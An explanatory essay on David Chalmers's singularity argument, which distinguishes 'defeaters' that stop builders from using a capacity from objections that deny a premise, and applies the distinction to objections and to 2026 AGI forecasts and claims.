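# Defeaters and Denied Premises in the Singularity Argument

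## The singularity argument and its definition of a defeater

The singularity argument is a philosophical argument that there will be machines far more intelligent than any human, because each generation of intelligent machines will build a better one. David Chalmers, a philosopher known mostly for his writing on consciousness, published the best-known version in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Two years later the journal published two special issues of replies from philosophers, AI researchers and others.

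Chalmers's prediction of superintelligent machines is conditional. He qualified each premise, and the conclusion, with the words "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that nothing stops the builders from doing what they are able to do. A critic can therefore object in two ways. One is to accept every premise and point to something, such as a war or a ban, that would halt the process from outside. The other is to argue that a premise is false because the builders could never do what Chalmers says they can. The two are easy to confuse because in ordinary speech anything that would prevent the outcome might be called a "defeater", whereas Chalmers uses the word more narrowly.

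### Good's machine and the three premises

The core of the reasoning comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which is mostly about how brains work and how an artificial one might. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he noted, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

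Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in a step that Good left to the reader. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best that humans can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Chalmers writes that we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines if every machine in turn does what it is capable of. His account of defeaters grows out of this condition, which Good did not include.

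Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean only the intelligence explosion, which he distinguishes from the speed explosion that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would end the series at some point. Either explosion could happen without the other, and Chalmers stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster.

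He then defines three levels of machine. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Only behaviour counts in these definitions: a system with the outputs of an intelligent being qualifies, whether or not it is conscious. With these in hand the argument is short:

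1. *Equivalence.* Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it is slightly longer than "before long". Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who brought the word "singularity" into this use, predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though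 he gave it better than even odds before 2100. The long spans protect the premises from many objections. For example, someone who thinks human-level machines are eighty years away does not disagree with premise 1.

### Capacity and manifestation

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back a long way. People, or the machines that come after them, might lose interest in building anything more intelligent than themselves, or might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research.

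Chalmers's definition of a defeater uses the terms *capacity* and *manifest*. Someone has a capacity to do a thing if they will do it when sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. They manifest the capacity when they actually do the thing. A strong swimmer who stays ashore because of a storm, or because she would rather read, has the capacity to cross the lake but does not manifest it. Her neighbour, who never learned to swim, lacks the capacity whatever the weather or his mood. Because manifesting a capacity takes both motivation and favourable circumstances, Chalmers divides defeaters into *motivational* ones, which involve a missing or contrary will, and *situational* ones, which involve bad circumstances.

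Chalmers writes of a war that sets back our "technological capacity", which sounds like the loss of a capacity rather than a failure to use one. After such a war nobody could sit down and build an intelligent machine, but nobody could do that in 2010 either. The capacity that matters to the argument is what human beings would manage over centuries, given the will and tolerable conditions, including the learning they would have to do on the way. On that reading, a ruined civilisation is a case of very unfavourable circumstances, which is how Chalmers classifies it.

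Chalmers notes in a parenthesis that defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity would make the conclusion near-trivial. The conclusion would then be that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, which would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. If no mind could be more intelligent than a human mind, that fact would itself count as a defeater. On the narrow definition, the conclusion is false if humans and their machines could not create superintelligence even when they wanted to and nothing interfered.

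Some critics, though not all, still think the clause makes the argument empty. Jesse Prinz doubts that we will see a singularity, but he grants in Prinz (2013) that the qualified conclusion is a substantive claim. He adds that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which is right if the premises are true. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers Prinz's suggestion that disease, weapons or environmental ruin may wipe us out first with "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and says that he is happy enough with the limited conclusion.

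Chalmers's support for each premise also distinguishes having a capacity from using it. Each time, he first claims that someone will be able to do something. He then concludes that they will do it absent defeaters, because, by definition, systems manifest their relevant capacities when there are no defeaters.

In his main case for premise 1, he reasons that the human brain is a machine, that before long we will be able to emulate it (to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour), and that if we do so there will be AI. From these steps he can conclude only that we will be able to make AI, and he needs the definitional claim to reach the premise. His second case has the same structure. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if blind evolution could do it, then *we can* do it.

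For premise 2 he introduces an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from an extendible method, it is true by definition that we will be able to extend the method and that doing so will give AI+. The substantive claim is that AI will come from such a method, or will quickly lead to one. Even then, it doesn't follow that AI+ will exist, because somebody must first extend the method.

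Premise 3 is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Chalmers needs the step from any AIₙ to an AIₙ₊₁, and he takes it apart into three claims:

- AIₙ was created by AIₙ₋₁ and is more intelligent than it. This is true by definition.
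- Absent defeaters, AIₙ will manifest its capacities to create intelligent systems. This is true by definition as well.
- If AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then it has the capacity to create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. This one is substantive, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

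Enough steps of size δ then add up to superintelligence.

The definitional part of a premise makes no claim that could be false, so if a premise is false, its claim about capacity must be false. People who restate the argument briefly tend to lose this distinction. The summary in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, goes in two sentences from human-level systems having "the ability" to develop superior ones to superintelligent systems that "would quickly self-improve". It omits the clause about defeaters, which belongs between the two claims.

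### Self-amplification, correlation, manifestation

Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability, since a better programmer can presumably create systems that are better at programming. H is something we care about for its own sake, such as skill at some kind of reasoning, and it has to rise when G rises far enough.

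The mathematics is brief. For any system x, let G(x) be its level of G, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. Two conditions make G self-amplifying, starting from us:

- G′(us) > G(us), so that we can create something with more G than we have.
- If one system has more G than another, then its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio. This has to hold for all the systems descended from us.

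Let AI₁ be the best system that we can create, and let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(us), which is more than 1. By the second condition, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(us), and G′(us) equals G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times the G of AI₁. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold rise in G, log_δ(100) generations are enough, or 49 if each generation gains 10%. If H lags, so that a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, 73 are enough at the same rate of gain.

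The algebra shows only that each system is *able* to create the next, so the next system exists only if the previous one actually creates it. Chalmers summarizes the analysis as an equation: self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation equals singularity. Any of the three terms can fail, and he names the failures after them.

*Structural obstacles* are ways self-amplification could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit that humans are already near. Higher levels might exist but be out of reach because the process can't take off from where we are. Or the gains might shrink, with a 10% improvement making possible a 5% improvement and then one of 2.5%, so that the total stays well short of superintelligence.

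*Correlation obstacles* arise when one capacity explodes but no other capacity of interest increases with it. Machines might become excellent programmers, each writing a better successor, yet remain mediocre at settling scientific questions, waging war or making peace. Chalmers considers it an open question how much correlation to expect, but he suspects there will be enough to make an explosion interesting. One reason is that a very capable designer that lacks some skill may still be able to build a system that has it.

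*Manifestation obstacles* arise when the capacities are all present but somebody or something does not use them. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" only for these obstacles. He considers them the most serious of the three kinds and thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though he also finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

Other writers have used the term more loosely. The physicist Uziel Awret, who edited the journal's first special issue, correctly reports Chalmers's definition of a defeater in *Introduction* (Awret 2012) but a few pages later describes two of the commentators, Drew McDermott and Pamela McCorduck, as expecting "structural defeaters". Chalmers's definition rules these out, because a structural obstacle is a missing capacity and a defeater can only prevent a system from using a capacity it has. The slip matters because the clause "absent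 defeaters" would protect the argument from McDermott's objection if the objection described a defeater, but the objection, if sound, refutes the argument.

### How to sort an objection

Someone who denies the capacity denies a premise, while someone who accepts the capacity but denies that it will be exercised proposes a defeater. In practice, the quickest way to tell which kind of objection is being made is to assume that the builders have strong motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, as Chalmers's account of capacity allows, and check whether the obstacle remains. If it does, the objection denies a premise.

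Nuclear war is an easy case. Suppose that a war in 2060 destroys the laboratories, the chip factories and most of the people who know how to run them, and that as a result no one ever builds a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a superintelligent one. This is compatible with both premise 1 and Chalmers's conclusion, because they cover only what happens absent defeaters, and the war was a defeater.

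Someone might hold that no machine can do what a brain does, perhaps because she thinks that human thought involves a non-physical process that no engineer could copy. On her view, engineers would fail even with peace, money, enthusiasm and five hundred years, and nothing would have stopped them from exercising an ability, since they never had it. She denies the equivalence premise, and specifically the step in the case for it that says the brain is a machine. If she is right, Chalmers's argument is unsound, whereas the war would leave it sound but with its condition, the absence of defeaters, unmet. Chalmers later explained that a large part of the point was to make anyone who rejects the singularity be clear about which premises they are rejecting.

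An objection about timing can also be an objection about capacity. A critic who agrees that people could build human-level AI, but thinks it would take ten thousand years of steady work, denies premise 1, because "within centuries" is part of the premise. If the critic instead expects the delay because governments will keep shutting the research down, the objection proposes a defeater.

Correlation obstacles fit the test less neatly. None of the three numbered premises mentions science, warfare or anything else we might want a superintelligence for, so a critic could accept all of them, on some measure of intelligence, and still reject the link between G and H. Chalmers makes that link explicit only in the version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence, where it is a premise that the objection denies. The objection certainly isn't a defeater, because the machines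 in question are exercising every capacity they have. The test gives no clear answer for a shortage of resources, which Chalmers concedes in a footnote might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

### Reasons that defeat beliefs

Philosophers used "defeater" as a technical term long before 2010, but in a different sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* traces the word to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who took "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts. Even when two parties have made an offer, an acceptance and an exchange of value, which is all a contract normally requires, fraud by one of them can void it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, applied the idea to reasons for believing things. In their sense, a defeater is roughly a condition that cancels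 or lowers the standing of a belief.

The standard classification is John Pollock's. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he describes a person who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan in Australia, she has a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. If she instead hears from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, that is also a rebutting defeater, though a weaker one, since ornithologists can be wrong. Suppose a reliable acquaintance, Simon, then tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This is a reason to doubt that Herbert's statement indicates the truth, but not a reason to think that all swans are white, because Herbert might have been right by accident. Pollock calls this an *undercutting* defeater.

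Simon's remark changes what it is reasonable to believe about swans, but it has no effect on the swans. A defeater in Chalmers's sense affects events, whether or not anyone knows about it. If an undetected asteroid is going to end civilisation in 2090, it will be a situational defeater, but it gives nobody today a reason to change their mind. Conversely, evidence that past forecasts of AI rested on bad data might undercut someone's belief that human-level machines are coming, but it would not slow the development of those machines.

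Confusion is likely because both of the objections sorted above could supply defeaters in Pollock's sense. A good argument that no machine can do what a brain does is a rebutting defeater for the belief that there will be AI, and so is good evidence that a nuclear war is coming. In Chalmers's sense, only the war itself is a defeater.

The two senses do meet in one case, that of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that any prediction assumes that nothing outside the situation as modelled will intervene in time to upset it. A forecaster usually leaves that assumption unstated, and when something does intervene, she gives up the forecast but keeps the evidence she based it on. Pollock makes this the mark of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can force a person to retract the conclusion without retracting any premise. Anyone who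 gives up the conclusion of a deductive argument has to give up a premise too. Chalmers turned what would have been a defeasible forecast into a deductive argument by writing "absent defeaters" into both the premises and the conclusion. News of a coming war would still be a rebutting defeater for the unqualified forecast that there will be superintelligence, but it does not count against Chalmers's conclusion, which a critic can reject only by denying a premise.

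## The objection that human-level AI will never arrive

Some people reject the singularity argument at its first step because they think no machine will ever match even an average human. They may think that engineers cannot build a mind, that the work would take tens of thousands of years, or that a war will come first. Only a critic who expects a war can accept premise 1, Chalmers's claim that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

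### The emulation and evolution arguments

Chalmers's main argument for premise 1 starts from the brain and has three steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and he points out that every other organ appears to be one. He supports step 2 by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that we could emulate any machine by simulating those processes closely enough. He adds that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological systems and have met no obvious limit. Step 3 is partly true by definition, since an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. The remaining claim is that a system with those patterns is AI.

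Only step 2 mentions a capacity. Step 1 is about what the brain is, and step 3 is about what a successful emulation would amount to.

The evolutionary argument has two steps. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long. The second step is supported by the fact that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, ought to manage the job much faster. Chalmers then specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck must deny the first step. Someone who thinks that the history of life was too complicated to reproduce would still deny the second.

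Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem, which Chalmers discusses in his 2012 reply. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it had arisen only once or twice in the universe, anyone asking how it evolved would live on a planet where it did. Its evolution here may therefore tell us little about how hard it is to evolve. Chalmers has some sympathy with the *self-indication assumption*, which reduces the problem by favouring hypotheses that imply more intelligent observers. He also thinks the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is evidence that it isn't so hard. Still, he decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest premise 1 mainly on emulation.

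The selection problem is what John Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. It weakens a reason for believing premise 1 but gives no reason to think the premise is false, so a critic who wants to refute the premise needs a further argument.

### Reasons to think we could never do it

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, and Lucas thought that a human mind could see that a statement was true even when a given machine could not prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, on different grounds, that no computational machine could emulate human thought. If any of these arguments shows that nobody could ever build AI, premise 1 is false.

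Chalmers thinks the arguments fail, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on refuting them. Premise 1 is about artificial systems, which need not be computers. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows explicit rules for manipulating symbols, but he allows that it may be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. If either is right about the brain, engineers might build something that uses the same processes. To deny premise 1, Penrose or Dreyfus would have to add that no artefact could ever use them.

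Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, made a similar case in the 2012 symposium. He held that humans are systems more powerful than any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), whereas AI cannot be. Chalmers replies that Bringsjord gives no argument there for the claim about humans. He adds that if humans are natural systems with this greater power, then nature contains non-computational processes, and he sees no obvious reason why we could not use them too.

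Cartesian dualism is harder for Chalmers to answer in this way. On this view, some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are non-physical and help determine what the brain does. To refute premise 1, the dualist must not only reject step 1 on these grounds but also claim that nobody could emulate or artificially create the non-physical part. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

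Among the other contributors to the symposium, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Awret reads Greenfield as rejecting the first two steps of the emulation argument, and thinks that Heylighen seems to do the same. Chalmers answers that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can give the system a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. He concedes that this might take more resources. If objections of this type are correct, the project is larger, but premise 1 is false only if the larger project is impossible or takes too long.

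### Too complex to copy in time

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could copy a system as complex as the brain. Awret and Chalmers give different accounts of his objection. According to Awret, Plotnitsky holds that we cannot simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. That would remove one of the supports for step 2, but the step could survive because an emulation needs only enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. According to Chalmers, Plotnitsky worries that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate "before long". On that reading, Plotnitsky is denying the timeframe in premise 1.

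Chalmers responds with a rough schedule. He thinks people will probably be able to simulate single cells, the connections between them and how those connections change before 2100. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its environment, which takes the project to about 2300. A report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested that emulation might be possible within decades, but Chalmers doubts this. He admits that his own figures are seat-of-the-pants estimates, so they are more useful as an illustration of what he means by a conservative timeframe than as evidence that three centuries will be enough.

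He says less about the complexity of evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years and involved far more than one brain. His main point is that artificial evolution doesn't have to repeat that history, as long as it reaches intelligence by some route. He would be surprised if intelligence required more complexity than people could match within centuries, but he has no decisive argument that it doesn't.

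### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle and Ned Block attacked step 3. In Searle's best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. If Searle and Block are right, a system can behave like an intelligent being without having a mind, so even a perfect emulation of a brain might not be intelligent.

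Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of mentality. But he sets this issue aside in the singularity argument by measuring intelligence only through behaviour. Under that definition, someone can agree with Searle about understanding and still accept premise 1. She might then expect machines to design weapons, run companies and build better machines without understanding anything, and Chalmers argues that such machines would still transform the world.

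A lack of understanding that never affects behaviour would not stop anyone from building AI in Chalmers's sense, so it neither falsifies premise 1 nor counts as a defeater. Whether the machines understand anything would still matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether we could wrong them.

### What a failure to arrive would prove

A critic may instead say that we will destroy ourselves or lose interest before anyone builds AI. Either event would be a defeater, so the critic can still accept every step of both arguments.

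The two sorts of critic predict the same outcome, so the outcome alone can't show which was right. Suppose it is 2300, Chalmers's schedule has run out, and nobody has built a machine as intelligent as an average human. If premise 1 had been true and there had been no defeaters, AI would exist by now, so either the premise was false or a defeater prevented AI.

There could also be both a defeater and an inability to build human-level AI. A war in 2060, for example, might have destroyed the laboratories of people who would never have succeeded anyway. Discovering the war would explain why the missing machines are poor evidence against Chalmers, but it would not show that he was right. Read literally, premise 1 is true in any history that contains a defeater, because it covers only histories without one. But Chalmers's arguments for it are about what we will be *able* to do, and a historian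 in 2300 would want to know whether he was right about that.

Her best evidence would be the record of attempts to build human-level AI. If two centuries of well-funded, peaceful and enthusiastic work failed to produce it, that would count heavily against the capacity to build it. But if the work had stopped in 2040 because of a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed, she would know little more about that capacity than people knew in 2040.

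Someone trying to learn why human-level AI never arrived could look at how the work went before it stopped. If researchers had emulated the brain of a worm, then a fly, then a mouse, and a government had closed their laboratory as they began on larger brains, she would have good reason to blame the government. If an emulation copied a human brain in every known physical detail yet behaved nothing like a person, that would be evidence that the brain is more than a machine, provided she had first ruled out mistakes in the copying.

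Loss of interest would be harder to interpret because failure can cause it. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a long series of optimistic predictions, each followed by disappointment and reassessment. If people abandoned the field in 2150 after a century without progress, their disinclination would look like a motivational defeater, but they might have lost interest because they could not build human-level AI. The historian would need to find out whether progress or interest stopped first.

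Success would be much easier to interpret. A single working system would prove that people had the capacity to build it.

Past failed predictions are weak evidence for similar reasons. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 article that the singularity would come by 2021, and later marked the article as obsolete. His miss is not direct evidence against a premise that allows centuries. Still, Chalmers thinks the record of failed predictions should change our expectations significantly.

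### Doubts about a method

Many current doubts about human-level AI concern the way companies are trying to build it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's systems, believes these models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published in the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026.

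Premise 1 can still be true if LeCun is right. Chalmers listed four ways in which people might create AI: emulating a brain, evolving a population of programs, writing the program directly, and building a system that learns. He doubted that writing the program directly would work, but did not treat this as a reason to doubt premise 1. Large language models are one product of the learning approach. To argue from LeCun's view that premise 1 is false, a critic would also have to rule out all other learning systems, emulation, and artificial evolution.

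The method matters far more to anyone who predicts AI within a few years, because there may be no time to try another if it fails. Chalmers's longer timeframe allows for several failed attempts.

### Forecasts and their wording

Forecasters mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each survey defines differently. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

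The definition was more demanding than Chalmers's, which requires only the intelligence of an average human, at any price. The system had to be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The survey question also made no exception for defeaters, so the median expert's remaining 20% covers wars, bans and a loss of interest as well as the possibility that nobody could build such a system. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 should give premise 1 at least that chance, because the premise has a lower bar, a later deadline and an exemption for defeaters. The dates look less firm when the two answers are combined. Multiplying the medians, which is only a rough guide, gives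 about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers the definition of AGI used by the forecasting website Metaculus too strict in one respect, because it includes robotics, and too lax in another, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or make new scientific discoveries. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same definition, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. The difference between that forecast and the 2026 panel's can't be attributed purely to a change of mind, because the questions also differed.

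There is also evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours on this measure, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

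Much shorter forecasts followed in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from its own models. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They added the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which works like "absent defeaters" but covers only one kind of defeater.

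The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying they were proprietary, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that different people are forecasting different things.

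One of those differences matters for premise 1. A system could be superhuman at AI research and still be worse than an average person at much else, in which case it might not count as AI in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers noted that the path to superintelligence need not, in principle, start from human-level AI, because a less intelligent system that could improve itself might get there too. He wasn't sure that such systems were possible. If they are, superintelligence could arrive even if a critic is right that nobody will set out and build human-level AI.

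### The claim that AGI is already here

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Days before, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

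OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two points of his ten-point definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

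Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goal the player must work out. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which do not allow this. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* emphasise the lower score, which is the right one for comparing companies. The higher score is arguably more relevant to premise 1, since a capacity is what a system can do in reasonably favourable circumstances, and human players remember their last move. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

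The argument intensified in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 23 November, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that the proof was still under scrutiny. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified and added that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

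In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, excluding physical work and dealing with people. By this standard he judges Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, to be "almost" AGI, though it still falls well short of human ability in places.

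Chalmers defines human-level AI by comparison with an average human, not an expert, which should make it easier to achieve. But he assumes a single measure of intelligence and requires only that it agree well enough with our intuitive judgments. An average person can learn to drive but could not help prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the measure lets skill at mathematics make up for weakness at driving, premise 1 may already have come true. If it requires every ordinary ability, premise 1 has not yet come true, but Chalmers's timeframe still leaves centuries for it to do so.

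## The objection that AI will stop at human level

A critic may accept that engineers will build a machine as intelligent as an average person but doubt that they will get much further. She accepts premise 1 of the singularity argument and rejects premise 2, Chalmers's claim that if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, absent defeaters.

### Extendible methods

Computer products quickly become obsolete because somebody makes better ones, and Chalmers expects the same to happen to AI. He argues that an extendible method will produce AI, and that extending the method will then produce AI+. Since an extendible method is by definition easy to improve, a critic has to dispute the claim that AI will come from one.

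Improving a method of producing intelligence does not always produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is the usual method, and Chalmers points out that better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit. Engineers could make a crude emulation more intelligent by copying the brain more accurately, but only until it performed as well as the original. Emulating an average brain this way would produce at most average intelligence.

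This concession is awkward because emulation is also his main support for premise 1. The method he uses to argue that human-level AI will come might not take AI beyond that level. He therefore claims only that either an extendible method will produce AI or the method that produces it will soon lead to an extendible one. Scientists could alter emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works. Emulations could also do research themselves, in large numbers and on fast hardware. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would not count as more intelligent, since he excludes mere speed, but it could do a thousand years of work on a better method in a year.

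The repair depends on timing. If people learned little from emulations and took another three centuries to find an extendible method, premise 2 would be false even if AI+ eventually came. The other routes to AI carry less of this risk. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible at all, learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it.

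### An upper limit, or a limit on the builders

The critic might say that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Because many people are more intelligent than average, the limit would have to be at or a little above the level of the most intelligent people. A weaker version is that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent minds are possible but no easy path leads to them from minds like ours.

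The objector might instead argue that much more intelligent minds could exist, perhaps on other planets, but that human beings could not create one. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff.

A limit on intelligence at the human level would count against premise 2 and would not be a defeater. A defeater stops people from doing something they could otherwise do. A worldwide treaty against building anything more intelligent than a human would be a defeater, since engineers could go ahead if governments repealed it. But if no mind can be more intelligent than ours, or if such minds are possible but humans can't build them, repealing every law and spending any amount of money would make no difference. In both cases there could be AI and no defeaters but no AI+, which premise 2 rules out.

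Chalmers argues that it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence had an upper limit at our level, since the range of possible computations is vast and there is no reason evolution would have stopped at the best of them. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the firmest sceptics in the 2012 symposium, partly agrees. He thinks it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, but premise 2 requires only that an intelligence slightly greater than the most intelligent human's be possible.

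The possibility that human intelligence is a local maximum is harder to dismiss, since evolution moves by small steps and could have become stuck there. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are probably many paths upward. Designers also don't have to move by small steps. They can go straight to a promising kind of system that is very different from a brain, which he calls "hill-leaping".

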